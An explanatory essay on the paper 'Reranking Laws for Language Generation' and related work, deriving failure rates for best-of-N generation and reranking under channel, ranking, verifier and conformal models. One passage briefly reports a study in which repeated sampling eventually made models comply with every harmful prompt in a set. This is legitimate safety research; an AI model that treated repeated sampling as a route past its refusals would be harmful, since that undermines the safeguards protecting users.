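# António Farinhas's "Reranking Laws for Language Generation" and what it guarantees

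## The paper and its model of generating and choosing answers

*Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (2024), by António Farinhas, Haau-Sing Li and André Martins, is about a common way to make a language model's output more reliable. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a second procedure picks one to return. The authors treat these two stages as a sender and a receiver on noisy communication channels, and use that analogy to work out how the chance of returning a bad answer changes as the number of answers grows. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

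"Reranking Laws for Language Generation" is motivated by the occasional serious mistakes that language models make. Models hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent text with no basis in fact or in the document they are translating, and Farinhas and colleagues point out that users get no clear indication of when a model will fail or how badly. A medicine leaflet that is translated well on average can still give a patient the wrong dose. The most common remedy, by their account, is to steer the model itself, using human preferences or a model trained to predict them. Generating many answers and choosing among them leaves the model unchanged but uses more computation on each question. People were already doing this, but Farinhas and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of returning an unacceptable answer goes to zero as the number of answers grows, even if the choosing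 procedure makes mistakes and the answers tend to go wrong together. They then fit the predicted curves to data from code generation, medical translation and reasoning problems.

Farinhas wrote the paper as a doctoral student at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, with Martins, his supervisor, and Li, of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Much of his earlier work was on translation. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), written with Patrick Fernandes and others, compares ways of producing and ranking candidate translations. In *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023) applied the same approach to ChatGPT and two open models. In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) gave another kind of statistical guarantee, a bound on the expected loss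 of a model's predictions when new data may not resemble the old. Farinhas defended his thesis, "Quality-Controlled and Reliable Language Generation: From Applications to Theory", on July 22, 2025, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *PhD Public Defense* for the day and his Sword Health profile, *António Farinhas*, for the year. He now works at Sword Health on evaluating language models for healthcare.

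### Generators and rerankers

The generator, usually a language model, writes N answers to a question, and each answer is called a candidate. A language model builds text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Drawing each piece at random from those probabilities gives a different text on each run, so N runs give N candidates. Beam search, an older method, keeps only the most probable partial texts as it goes, and its candidates tend to resemble one another.

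The reranker orders the candidates and returns the top one. The simplest reranker is a majority vote. If six out of ten attempts at an arithmetic problem end in 42, the vote returns 42. Voting suits short answers, but Farinhas, de Souza and Martins note that it works badly for translation, because the output is long and two good translations of a sentence seldom match exactly.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces exact agreement with similarity. It returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others. Suppose a model has translated one line of a leaflet three times, as "take two tablets daily", "take two tablets a day" and "take twelve tablets daily". A vote ends in a three-way tie. Now take some measure of similarity that gives 0.9 to the first and second translations, 0.6 to the first and third, and 0.5 to the second and third. The averages are then 0.75 for the first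 translation, 0.70 for the second and 0.55 for the third, so the method returns the first. In general, with a similarity function u and M sampled texts y₁, …, y_M standing in for human reference translations, each candidate y gets the score

(1/M) × [u(y₁, y) + u(y₂, y) + … + u(y_M, y)]

and the highest score wins. The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from choosing a candidate that differs from what a good translator would have written. The method discards the odd one out, which is what one wants when errors are scattered. If most of the candidates had said twelve tablets, it would have returned twelve.

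This method also takes a lot of computation, because comparing every candidate with every other requires on the order of N² comparisons, about 10,000 for a hundred candidates. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Farinhas and his co-authors stopped at 100 candidates for this method and went up to 200 for quality estimation, which needs only N evaluations. A quality estimator is a model that looks at the source sentence and one candidate, without a reference translation, and predicts how good a human would judge the candidate to be. Reward models do much the same job outside translation. Developers train them on human judgments of which answer is better, and the trained model scores each new answer. For computer code, the reranker can run the candidates against tests.

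Another method is to ask the language model to choose among its own candidates. Farinhas, de Souza and Martins tried this with the spring 2023 version of ChatGPT, using five candidates per sentence. The results were about as good as a single translation generated with the usual low randomness, and worse than those from quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. They also found that combining candidates with an external scoring model reduced the number of hallucinated translations, which was some direct evidence by 2023 that the approach helps with the errors that motivate the later paper.

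### Repetition codes

The parallel with communication starts with noisy channels, such as a disk drive or telephone line that sometimes turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay explains that engineers can either improve the hardware or accept the noisy channel and add an encoder before it and a decoder after it, so that the decoder can detect and correct errors. Training a better language model corresponds roughly to improving the hardware, while generating many candidates and reranking them corresponds to adding the encoder and decoder.

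The simplest such scheme is a repetition code. The sender transmits every bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111, and the receiver takes a majority vote. If 101 arrives, the receiver reads it as 1 and has corrected an error. If 001 arrives, two flips have occurred and the receiver gets it wrong. With a 10% chance of a flip on each bit, independent of the others, the chance of two or three flips is

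3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%. The price is three transmissions for every bit. More copies push the error down further, and MacKay works out that about 60 are enough to reach 10⁻¹⁵, the level he wants from a saleable disk drive.

### The paper's channel

Farinhas and colleagues apply this to language. A question q, for instance a sentence to translate, has a set X(q) of acceptable answers, which can be large because a sentence has many adequate translations. The sender picks N messages x₁, …, x_N from X(q) and sends each through its own noisy channel. The channels output the candidates y₁, …, y_N. The noise represents the generator's mistakes. For example, a channel may turn "take two tablets daily" into "take twelve tablets daily". The receiver is the reranker, which receives only the candidates, orders them and returns the top one, written g(y₁,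 …, y_N). The system fails if that answer lies outside X(q).

The paper includes the clean messages, the x's, so that it can apply the mathematics of channels. A language model does not actually hold a correct translation and then garble it on the way out. In the simple cases below, the x's drop out of the result, leaving only the single-sample error rate ε, which is the probability that a candidate is unacceptable.

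The model differs greatly from ordinary communication because the receiver can output any acceptable message, meaning any member of X(q). On a telephone line, the receiver has to recover the particular message that the sender chose. In the model, the N messages can differ from one another when they are sent, and a channel can turn one acceptable translation into another without doing any harm.

In another respect the language case is more restricted. Communication engineers have much better codes than repetition. With the Hamming code that MacKay introduces next, the sender transmits seven bits for every four bits of message, and chooses the three extra bits so that together they expose errors. A generator that draws each candidate separately can't design redundancy in this way and can only draw more candidates.

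### What "asymptotically error-free" means

Write P_err(N; q) for the failure rate, the probability that the answer finally returned for question q is unacceptable when there are N candidates:

P_err(N; q) = P( g(Y₁, …, Y_N) ∉ X(q) | q )

The capital Y's indicate that the candidates are random. The protocol, meaning the generator and reranker together, is asymptotically error-free if P_err(N; q) goes to zero as N goes to infinity. In other words, for any failure rate above zero, the protocol's error probability stays below that rate once there are enough candidates.

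A system is asymptotically error-free if its failure rate approaches zero as the number of candidates, N, grows. The rate need not be small at any practical N, and it can fall slowly. For example, a failure rate of 1/N meets the definition but takes a thousand candidates to reach 0.1%. A proof that a system is asymptotically error-free is therefore much more useful when it comes with a formula for the failure rate.

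### Perfect choice and random choice

Two cases are easy to work out in full. In both, each of the N candidates is unacceptable with the same probability ε.

Take a perfect reranker first, one that returns an acceptable answer whenever at least one candidate is acceptable. It can fail only if every candidate is bad. If the candidates are also independent, so that one going wrong makes another no more or less likely to go wrong, the probabilities multiply:

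P_err(N; q) = ε × ε × … × ε = ε^N

For any ε below 1, the failure rate ε^N approaches zero exponentially as N grows, since each extra candidate multiplies it by ε. The coverage, 1 − ε^N, is the probability that the pool contains at least one acceptable answer.

A perfect reranker is a far better decoder than the majority vote of a repetition code. Coding theorists distinguish flipped bits, which look like any others, from erased bits, which the receiver can see are missing. According to Error Correction Zoo's *Repetition code*, n copies allow the receiver to correct up to (n − 1)/2 flips but as many as n − 1 erasures, because one good copy is enough if the receiver can see which copies are damaged. A perfect reranker also needs only one good candidate, because it always picks a good one if there is one. When each candidate or copy has a 10% chance of being wrong, a perfect reranker reaches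 an overall error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ with 15 candidates, while a majority vote needs about 60 copies. A perfect reranker also works with a generator that is wrong more often than right, which a majority vote on single bits can't do.

At the other extreme, the reranker picks a candidate at random and pays no attention to quality. Each candidate has a 1/N chance of selection and a probability ε of being unacceptable, so the failure rate is

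P_err(N; q) = N × (1/N) × ε = ε

N cancels, so a thousand candidates are no better than one, and the system is asymptotically error-free only if ε is zero. The result holds even if the candidates are not independent.

With ε = 0.3 and ten candidates, the perfect reranker fails on about one question in 170,000 (a probability of 0.3¹⁰), while the random one fails on 30% of them. The generator and the pool of candidates are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how the answer is chosen.

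The value of ε depends on the question as well as the generator. For a question with ε = 0.3, a perfect reranker needs six candidates to bring the failure rate below 0.1%. For a hard question with ε = 0.9, it needs 66. Current translation systems show something like this spread. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) sampled 1,024 candidate translations for each sentence and measured how many were needed to get most of the benefit. With one translation model, about 60% of sentences had at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, and many of the others kept improving beyond that. These figures are based on average quality, so they don't test ε^N, but they suggest that no single N is right for every question.

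The formula ε^N rests on two assumptions that real systems break. One is that the system always picks the best candidate. Farinhas, de Souza and Martins had seen the effect of imperfect choice in their 2023 experiments, where they scored ChatGPT's English-to-German translations with COMET, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. Going from 5 candidates to 50 raised the score of the best candidate in the pool from 88.85 to 90.39, but the score of the candidate that the quality estimator picked rose only from 87.58 to 87.74. The best candidates' scores are somewhat inflated because COMET both selected and graded them, but the quality estimator evidently missed most of the improvement available from the extra candidates.

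The other assumption is that the N candidates fail independently. But they all come from one model answering one question, and a model that misreads an ambiguous dose once may well misread it ten times. If the ten candidates were always all right or all wrong, even a perfect reranker would do no better than a single candidate and would fail 30% of the time.

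## Theorems on rerankers that make mistakes

Farinhas and colleagues first let the reranker make mistakes while still assuming that the candidates fail independently, an assumption they relax later. The best of the N candidates has true rank 1 and the worst has true rank N. They describe the reranker's skill by the probabilities that the candidate it returns has true rank 1, 2, 3 and so on.

### The general formula

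Suppose that k of the N candidates are unacceptable. A perfect judge would put every acceptable candidate above every unacceptable one, so the bad ones fill the last k places in the true order. The system fails exactly when the reranker's pick comes from those places. Each candidate is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, so k follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over k gives the paper's equation 4:

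P_err(N) = Σ C(N, k) × ε^k × (1 − ε)^(N−k) × P(J > N − k), summed over k = 0, …, N

Here J is the true rank of the candidate the reranker picks, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k candidates are bad. The perfect reranker always has J = 1, which leaves only the term ε^N, and the random reranker gives ε.

The formula assumes that the distribution of J does not depend on k, though it may depend on N. The reranker is therefore as likely to return the third-best candidate when that candidate is excellent as when it is dangerous. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but some later work disagrees with it.

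### The Mallows model

The Mallows model is a probability distribution over orderings, centred on the correct one. An ordering's probability depends on how many pairs of candidates are the wrong way round, a count called the Kendall tau distance. If the true order is A, B, C and the reranker produces C, A, B, then C is wrongly ahead of both A and B, so the distance is 2. Each wrong pair multiplies the ordering's probability by q = e^−λ, a number between 0 and 1. (Here q no longer stands for the question, which stays fixed from here on.) With q = 0.5, the ordering C, A, B is a quarter as likely as the correct one. A perfect reranker corresponds to q = 0 and a random one to q = 1.

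Only the top place matters for the failure rate. A candidate of true rank j can reach the top only by passing j − 1 better candidates, which makes j − 1 wrong pairs. The possible orders of the remaining candidates contribute the same factor whatever j is. So the chance of picking true rank j is proportional to q^(j−1), or exactly

P(J = j) = (1 − q) × q^(j−1) / (1 − q^N)

With three candidates and q = 0.5, the chances are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If ε = 0.3, the pool contains one bad candidate with probability 0.441, two with probability 0.189 and three with probability 0.027, so equation 4 gives

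0.441 × 1/7 + 0.189 × 3/7 + 0.027 × 1 = 0.171

The system fails on 17.1% of attempts, against 2.7% with perfect choice.

For general N, the chance that the pick is among the last k candidates is (q^(N−k) − q^N)/(1 − q^N), and the binomial theorem does the averaging. The result is Proposition 1:

P_err(N) = ( [q(1 − ε) + ε]^N − q^N ) / (1 − q^N)

At ε = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the failure rate is 30% with one candidate, 1.25% with ten and 0.018% with twenty. Once N is large, each further candidate multiplies the failure rate by about q(1 − ε) + ε, which is 0.65 here, compared with 0.3 for a perfect reranker. Reaching a given failure rate therefore takes about 2.8 times as many candidates as with a perfect reranker. That increase is surprisingly small, given that this reranker returns the better of two candidates only two times in three.

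### Heavier tails

Under the Mallows model, the chance of picking a candidate falls exponentially with its true rank, so very bad picks are very rare. The paper's other model uses the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, better known from the study of word frequencies, in which the chance falls only as a power of the rank. It has two parameters, λ as before and γ between 0 and 1, and can be written

P(J = j) = 1 / [τ + (1 − γ) × λ × (j − 1)]^p, where p = 1/(1 − γ)

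and τ is whatever number makes the N probabilities add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the power p grows without limit and the Mallows model returns.

A Zipf-Mandelbrot reranker is also asymptotically error-free (Proposition 2), because the sum 1 + 1/2^p + 1/3^p + … is finite when p is greater than 1. Nearly all the probability therefore stays on some fixed stretch of top ranks, however many candidates there are. The bad candidates start at about rank (1 − ε)N, which moves further down the list as N grows. In their summary of results, Farinhas and colleagues list exponential decay for the Mallows model but only convergence to zero for this one.

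A reranker can favor better candidates and still have a failure rate that doesn't approach zero as the number of candidates N grows. Suppose it picks the candidate of true rank j with probability proportional to (N − j + 1)^r, for some fixed positive whole number r. With r = 1, it is ten times as likely to pick the best of ten candidates as the worst. With two candidates, it returns the better one two times in three, exactly like the Mallows reranker with q = 0.5. But at ε = 0.3 it still fails 12.8% of the time with ten candidates and 9.4% with a hundred, and its failure rate never drops below 9%.

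In general, as N grows, the failure rate approaches ε^(r+1), the failure rate of a perfect reranker with only r + 1 candidates. This is because, for large N, the reranker above picks each true rank with almost the same probability as one that draws r + 1 candidates at random from the pool and returns the best of them.

### Where the dividing line runs

With many candidates, the share of bad ones is close to ε, so the acceptable ones occupy roughly the top (1 − ε)N true ranks. Whether the pick is acceptable then depends on J/N, its true rank as a fraction of the pool. The failure rate goes to zero for every ε below 1 only if the chance that J/N exceeds any fixed positive fraction also goes to zero. The reranker must therefore pick from a smaller and smaller top fraction of the pool as the pool grows. Reliably picking from the top tenth isn't enough, because on a question with ε = 0.95, about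 half of the top tenth is bad.

The Mallows model builds this in, and in a very strong form. At q = 0.5, the pick comes from the true top ten 99.9% of the time, even among a million candidates. Rerankers that seem weak on small pools also do well on large ones. With q = 0.99, the model picks the better of two candidates only 50.25% of the time, but with a million candidates it picks from the best thousand with a probability above 99.99%. Nobody would expect that of a real quality estimator, which would have to separate thousands of near-identical translations, so holding q fixed while N grows is a much stronger assumption than it looks.

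Weak pairwise judgment can be enough if the comparisons are organised differently. In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and Li (2024) assume that the model has some chance of producing a correct solution and does better than random when comparing a correct solution with an incorrect one. They run the candidates through a knockout tournament and prove that the failure rate goes to zero, exponentially or as a power law depending on how the computation grows. In a league version, each candidate's score is its average win rate against several opponents. The reranker with r = 1 also does better than random on a pair, but its failure rate does not go to zero. The difference is that the tournament uses more comparisons as the computation grows, whereas the reranker produces one ordering that never becomes more selective.

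The Zipf-Mandelbrot model crosses the dividing line at the edge of its own parameter range. The paper allows γ = 0, where p = 1, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the proof of Proposition 2 no longer applies. The following calculation is not in the paper. At γ = 0 the chance of picking true rank j is 1/[τ + λ(j − 1)]. If τ stayed put as N grew, these chances would add up to more than 1, so τ has to grow too. For large N the sum is close to an integral, and the condition becomes

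(1/λ) × ln[(τ + λN)/τ] = 1

which gives τ = λNq/(1 − q). The failure rate is the part of the same integral that lies beyond rank (1 − ε)N, and N cancels:

P_err(N) → −ln(1 − ε(1 − q)) / λ

With ε = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the limit is 23.4%, not much better than the 30% for a single candidate. Under the condition on τ, the best candidate is only 1/q times as likely to be picked as the worst, or twice as likely here, however large the pool.

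For γ strictly between 0 and 1, Proposition 2 holds, but the same kind of calculation gives a failure rate that falls only about as N^(−γ/(1−γ)). At γ = 0.5 this is 1/N. With ε = 0.3 and q = 0.5 again, reaching a failure rate of 0.018% then takes roughly 20,000 candidates, compared with twenty for the Mallows reranker. At γ = 0.2, halving the failure rate takes sixteen times as many candidates.

### Verifiers that accept some wrong answers

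A ranking model describes the reranker by where its pick falls in the true order. Other authors start from the reranker's mistakes on individual candidates, and many of them find a failure rate that does not go to zero. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) studied verifiers such as unit tests, which some incorrect programs pass, so generating programs until one passes does not guarantee a correct one.

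Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turns this into an exact formula. Let the verifier accept an acceptable candidate with probability t and an unacceptable one with probability f. The system returns one of the accepted candidates at random, and Iyengar counts it as a failure if the verifier accepts none. The probability that the verifier accepts a given candidate is s = t(1 − ε) + fε, and the success rate is

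[t(1 − ε)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate gets through, and it goes to 1 quickly. The first is the share of accepted candidates that are in fact acceptable, and it does not depend on N at all. So success can never exceed

t(1 − ε) / (t(1 − ε) + fε)

A fairly good verifier might have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With ε = 0.3, the ceiling on the success rate is 0.63/0.66, or 95.5%, so the failure rate can't fall below 4.5%. Five candidates already bring it down to 5.0%, and all further candidates together lower it by only another half a percentage point. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require cutting the false-accept rate from 10% to about 0.2%. The ceiling also depends heavily on the question. With the same verifier and ε = 0.9, half of the accepted candidates are wrong.

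Asking the verifier several times and taking a majority may not help, because a verifier that accepts a plausible wrong answer once is likely to accept it again. Iyengar shows that repeated calls lower the ceiling whenever they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Suppose the verifier accepts each right answer 90% of the time, accepts one in eight of the wrong answers 80% of the time, and never accepts the rest. A single call then has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, as before. A majority over very many calls accepts every right answer but also that entire eighth of the wrong ones, so t rises to 1 and f to 0.125. The remaining failures rise from 4.5% to 5.1%.

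Many systems return the candidate with the highest score, and do not use a pass mark. For these, Iyengar finds that success converges to the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, express the same limit through the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong ones as the pass mark moves. Near the origin the pass mark is so strict that almost nothing gets through. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, the limiting success rate is

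m(1 − ε) / (m(1 − ε) + ε)

which is Iyengar's ceiling with m in place of t/f. A slope of 9 leaves the same 4.5% of failures as above. A slope of 1 is no better than picking at random, and a slope of 0 means that success ends at zero. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and success goes to 100%.

The early part of the scaling curve depends on the opposite corner of the ROC plot, where the pass mark is lenient. Dorner and colleagues study a system that keeps drawing candidates until one passes. They prove that its success rates measured up to any given budget are compatible with an eventual success rate of either 0% or 100%. Even if the ROC curve has the usual concave shape, a system that is still improving may soon stop or may continue towards 100%.

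### Competition between the highest scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses the same binomial split as equation 4, but its system picks the candidate with the highest score. The scores of right answers come from one distribution and those of wrong answers from another. The system succeeds if the highest score among the right answers beats the highest among the wrong ones. With many candidates, both of these scores come from the far upper tails of their distributions, so the averages hardly matter. The paper's Theorem 1 gives three possible limits for the success rate: 1, 0, or some value in between.

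The case of bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores is the clearest. Right answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the distribution with the larger spread eventually wins. If σ_c is larger, success tends to 1. If σ_w is larger, success tends to 0, even when right answers score higher on average. In that case extra candidates help at first and then do harm. Setting the two maxima equal gives a rough turning point, where the best score among the wrong answers catches up with the best among the right ones:

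n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

The formula leaves out the proportion of right answers in the pool, and the failure rate can start to rise well before n*. The formula is also very sensitive to the spreads. Suppose that right answers score one point higher on average and have σ_c = 1. Then n* is about 7 if σ_w is 1.5, about 260 if σ_w is 1.3, and about 5 × 10²¹ if σ_w is 1.1. In the last case, the reranker keeps improving over any practical number of candidates, although its failure rate approaches 1 as the number grows.

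Even when the success rate tends to 1, it does so slowly. Yano and colleagues find that when right answers have the larger spread, the failure rate falls as a power of n, not exponentially. When the spreads are equal and the mean for right answers is one point higher, it falls more slowly than any power of n. In that case, with ε = 0.3, the failure rate is about 1% with a thousand candidates and 0.2% with a million.

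Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reach compatible conclusions by treating a score as true quality plus random error. If the errors are Gaussian and independent of quality, choosing the highest score keeps getting better as more answers are sampled. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the failure rate levels off. If right answers have quality 1, wrong ones have quality 0 and the Laplace scale is 1, their formula gives a failure rate of 13.6% at ε = 0.3. With heavier tails, the highest score eventually stops indicating quality, and the failure rate rises back to ε. It can exceed ε if the errors are larger on wrong answers, as in the Gaussian case where their standard deviation is larger for wrong answers than for correct ones (σ_w > σ_c).

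Under the Mallows model, for any q and ε strictly between 0 and 1, the failure rate falls with every added candidate and tends to zero, so the model can't represent a plateau or a rise. The wider framework of equation 4 allows a plateau, for example when the reranker has weights (N − j + 1)^r. But if the chance of being picked never increases as true rank gets worse, then the last k candidates together have at most a k/N chance of selection, and the average failure rate can't exceed ε. Such a model therefore can't describe a reranker that ends up worse than a random choice.

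The difference comes from how each model treats an additional bad candidate. In the Mallows model, it joins the bottom of the true order, where the reranker almost never picks. In the model of Yano and colleagues, it is another draw from the wrong answers' score distribution, which gives a wrong answer another chance to get the highest score. For the reranker with σ_w = 1.3 and a question with ε = 0.3, the failure rate falls to a minimum of about 15% somewhere between 10 and 30 candidates, then rises. A Mallows curve fitted to the results with up to ten candidates would wrongly predict that the rate goes to zero.

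## Theorems on correlated candidates, and the kind of guarantee they give

Candidates that a model generates for the same question tend to share mistakes, so Farinhas and colleagues replace independence with a weaker assumption, that the candidates are exchangeable. This means that reordering a pattern of good and bad candidates doesn't change its probability, so good, bad, bad is as likely as bad, bad, good. Repeated sampling from a model meets this condition because every run works the same way. Beam search fails it because it lists candidates from most to least probable.

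Exchangeable candidates can still depend strongly on one another. If someone draws one coin from a bag of coins with different biases and tosses it ten times, the tosses are independent given that coin's bias. But to anyone who doesn't know the bias, nine tails in a row make a tenth more likely. According to de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. For reranking, the coin's bias corresponds to a hidden error rate τ between 0 and 1, which is drawn at random once for all N candidates. Each candidate is then unacceptable with probability τ, independently of the others. The average of τ is the single-sample error rate ε.

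### Averaging over the hidden error rate

Once τ is fixed, a perfect reranker fails with probability τ^N. Its overall failure rate is therefore the average of τ^N over the possible values of τ:

P_err(N) = E[τ^N]

This average is never below ε^N, so for a perfect reranker this kind of dependence can only do harm.

To get a formula, Farinhas and colleagues give τ a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to τ^(α−1) × (1 − τ)^(β−1). If α and β are both 1, the density is flat. Large values of both make a narrow peak, and values below 1 pile the probability up near 0 and 1. The mean is α/(α + β), and the failure rate works out as a product of N fractions:

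P_err(N) = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)

Each fraction is the probability that the next candidate is bad, given that all the earlier ones were. With α = β = 1, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × N/(N + 1), which equals 1/(N + 1). After nine bad candidates, the tenth is bad with probability 10/11. Independent candidates with the same ε of 0.5 would all be bad with probability 0.5^N. At N = 10, the failure rate is 9.1% with dependence and 0.1% without it. The dependent system needs 999 candidates to reach 0.1%.

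Proposition 3 covers the general case. With a perfect reranker and a Beta-distributed τ, the failure rate falls as N^−β, a power law, so doubling the number of candidates multiplies it by about 2^−β. With ε = 0.3 again, and α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, a failure rate below 0.1% requires about 4,000 candidates, compared with six when the candidates are independent.

### What the hidden rate stands for

If a model answers one fixed question repeatedly, with the same prompt and settings, its samples are independent. The question then has a single error rate, τ, and a perfect reranker's failure rate falls exponentially, as before. For example, if the model nearly always misreads a sentence with an ambiguous dose, that sentence has a τ close to 1. The candidates look dependent only when we average over many questions without knowing which are hard. Across a dataset, τ varies mostly because some questions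 are harder than others.

It can also vary for a single question if the system makes a random choice once, such as which worked examples to put in the prompt, and shares it among all the candidates. Making that choice separately for each candidate restores independence, but no similar remedy works for difficulty.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same puzzle. Earlier researchers had found that average success under repeated sampling follows a power law, although simple probability predicts exponential improvement on each problem. Schaeffer and colleagues examined each problem separately, using attempts by the Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems and attempts to make several leading models comply with 159 harmful prompts. Improvement was exponential on each problem or prompt, and the power law appeared only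 in the average.

They also prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1), where p = 1 − τ is the success rate of a single attempt. A Beta distribution has this form with b = β, which recovers the exponent in Proposition 3. Easy questions are solved quickly, so after N attempts most of the remaining failures come from questions with success rates of about 1/N or less. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the attack results improved faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every prompt within their budget, so there were no near-impossible prompts to slow the average down.

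*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same N^−β power law from a Beta distribution that explicitly represents easy and difficult questions. I find that these results differ from Proposition 3 only in what they treat as random, and do not conflict with it.

The difference matters when choosing N, because a power law fitted to a whole dataset describes the average over its questions and gives little information about how many candidates any one question needs.

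### Questions with no right answers in the pool

Proposition 4 does not require the error rate τ to follow a Beta distribution. If a reranker is asymptotically error-free with independent candidates for every τ between 0 and 1, it remains so when τ is random with any density on that interval. The Mallows and Zipf-Mandelbrot rerankers both meet this condition.

In the proof, the overall failure rate is the average, over τ, of the failure rate with independent candidates. That second rate goes to zero at each τ as N grows and never exceeds 1, so the limit can be taken inside the average, by the dominated convergence theorem. The case of a perfect reranker shows why this works. Since τ has a density, it equals 1 with probability zero, so there is some level, perhaps 0.9999, that τ exceeds on only 0.1% of questions. On all the others, the failure rate is at most 0.9999^N, which goes to zero as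 N grows.

Proposition 4 gives no rate, so "eventually" can mean after a very large number of candidates. For a Mallows reranker with a Beta-distributed τ, the integral behind Proposition 3 again gives a failure rate that scales as N^−β, but it is larger than a perfect reranker's by a factor of (1 − q)^−β. At q = 0.5, the Mallows reranker needs about twice as many candidates to reach the same failure rate. Proposition 4 does not apply to rerankers whose failure rate levels off above zero with independent candidates. For example, with weights N − j + 1, the failure rate tends to τ² at each τ, which averages to one third when α = β = 1.

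The condition that τ has a density also excludes questions that the model never answers correctly. If such questions make up a share m of the total, no reranker can bring the failure rate below m, because every candidate for them is bad. With m = 5% and a flat distribution of τ on the remaining questions, a perfect reranker fails on 9.8% of questions at N = 19 and still on 5.1% at N = 1,000. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats these questions as a limit of the model's capability that no amount of sampling can remove.

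A question can be hopeless in practice even if a language model gives every possible text some probability, because a success rate of 10^−30 is as good as zero for any feasible number of attempts. Many systems also cut off improbable continuations altogether, which can make the rate exactly zero. Data can't establish that a question is strictly hopeless. If 200 attempts all fail, the success rate could be zero, or it could be as high as 1.5% by the usual 95% bound. The failure curve would flatten if the rate were zero and keep falling if it were 1.5%.

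### Limits at infinity and bounds from labelled data

The four propositions describe a limit as N grows, under specific assumptions. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that a large N may be necessary, that they prove convergence rates in only a few cases, and that there is no simple way to check whether their models fit a particular reranker or distribution of τ. A hospital, for example, could not use the propositions alone to certify that its translation system fails on at most 1% of sentences.

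Conformal methods can support a claim of that kind. They use labelled examples, called calibration data, to bound the error on new examples without assuming a particular formula for it. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to repeated sampling. The system draws one answer at a time, discards it if its estimated quality is too low or if it nearly duplicates an earlier one, and otherwise adds it to a set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold. The calibration data determine the thresholds.

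Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence, and there are 100 labelled questions. A system that fails 10% of the time would have four or fewer failures with probability 2.4%, and five or fewer with probability 5.8%. So a setting passes if it has at most four failures, before a further correction for trying several settings. If no setting passes, the system abstains. In experiments on radiology reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples each, the average failure rate never exceeded the target.

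This guarantee holds with a finite amount of data and doesn't require modeling how the candidates depend on one another. It assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source. It holds on average over questions, and it covers only whether a set of answers contains at least one acceptable answer, so someone still has to choose from the set. "Acceptable" means whatever the labels measure, which for the news summaries was sufficient word overlap with a human summary.

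"Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control", by Farinhas and colleagues, relaxes the assumption that new data resemble the old. Exchangeability there concerns the calibration examples, not the candidates for one question. The method weights each calibration example, for instance giving recent ones more weight, and bounds the expected loss by the chosen target plus a penalty for drift. For each calibration example, the penalty adds the weighted statistical distance between the original data and the data with that example and the new one swapped. The proof requires a bounded loss that never increases as the prediction set grows. The distances are usually unknown, so often no one can calculate the bound's exact size.

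Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, calibrate how long a model should reason before it answers. Their system stops when the model's confidence passes an upper threshold, and it gives up when confidence fails to rise on schedule. Giving up saves the most computation when many questions are too hard for the model, which is also when extra candidates are wasted. When they calibrated on 50 labelled competition problems, the measured risk stayed below the target if they corrected for the small sample, but often exceeded it if they didn't. They assume that risk changes in one direction as the thresholds move. Calibrating on short problems and testing on long ones caused problems, mainly for the rule on giving up. The risk at the upper threshold counts only wrong answers given with high confidence, so it can be low in a system that often runs out of budget.

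Certifying very low failure rates in this way takes a lot of labelled data. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one question in a thousand, you need about 3,000 labelled questions with no failures. A reranking law can be extrapolated to such rates from less data, but only if its assumptions still hold beyond the measured range.

### Feedback and better codes

Farinhas and colleagues call repetition codes naive and inefficient, and suggest two ways to improve on them, one of which is feedback. In some communication systems, the receiver can request that a damaged message be sent again. A reranker could likewise request more candidates only when necessary. They cite the stopping rule of Quach and colleagues as an example.

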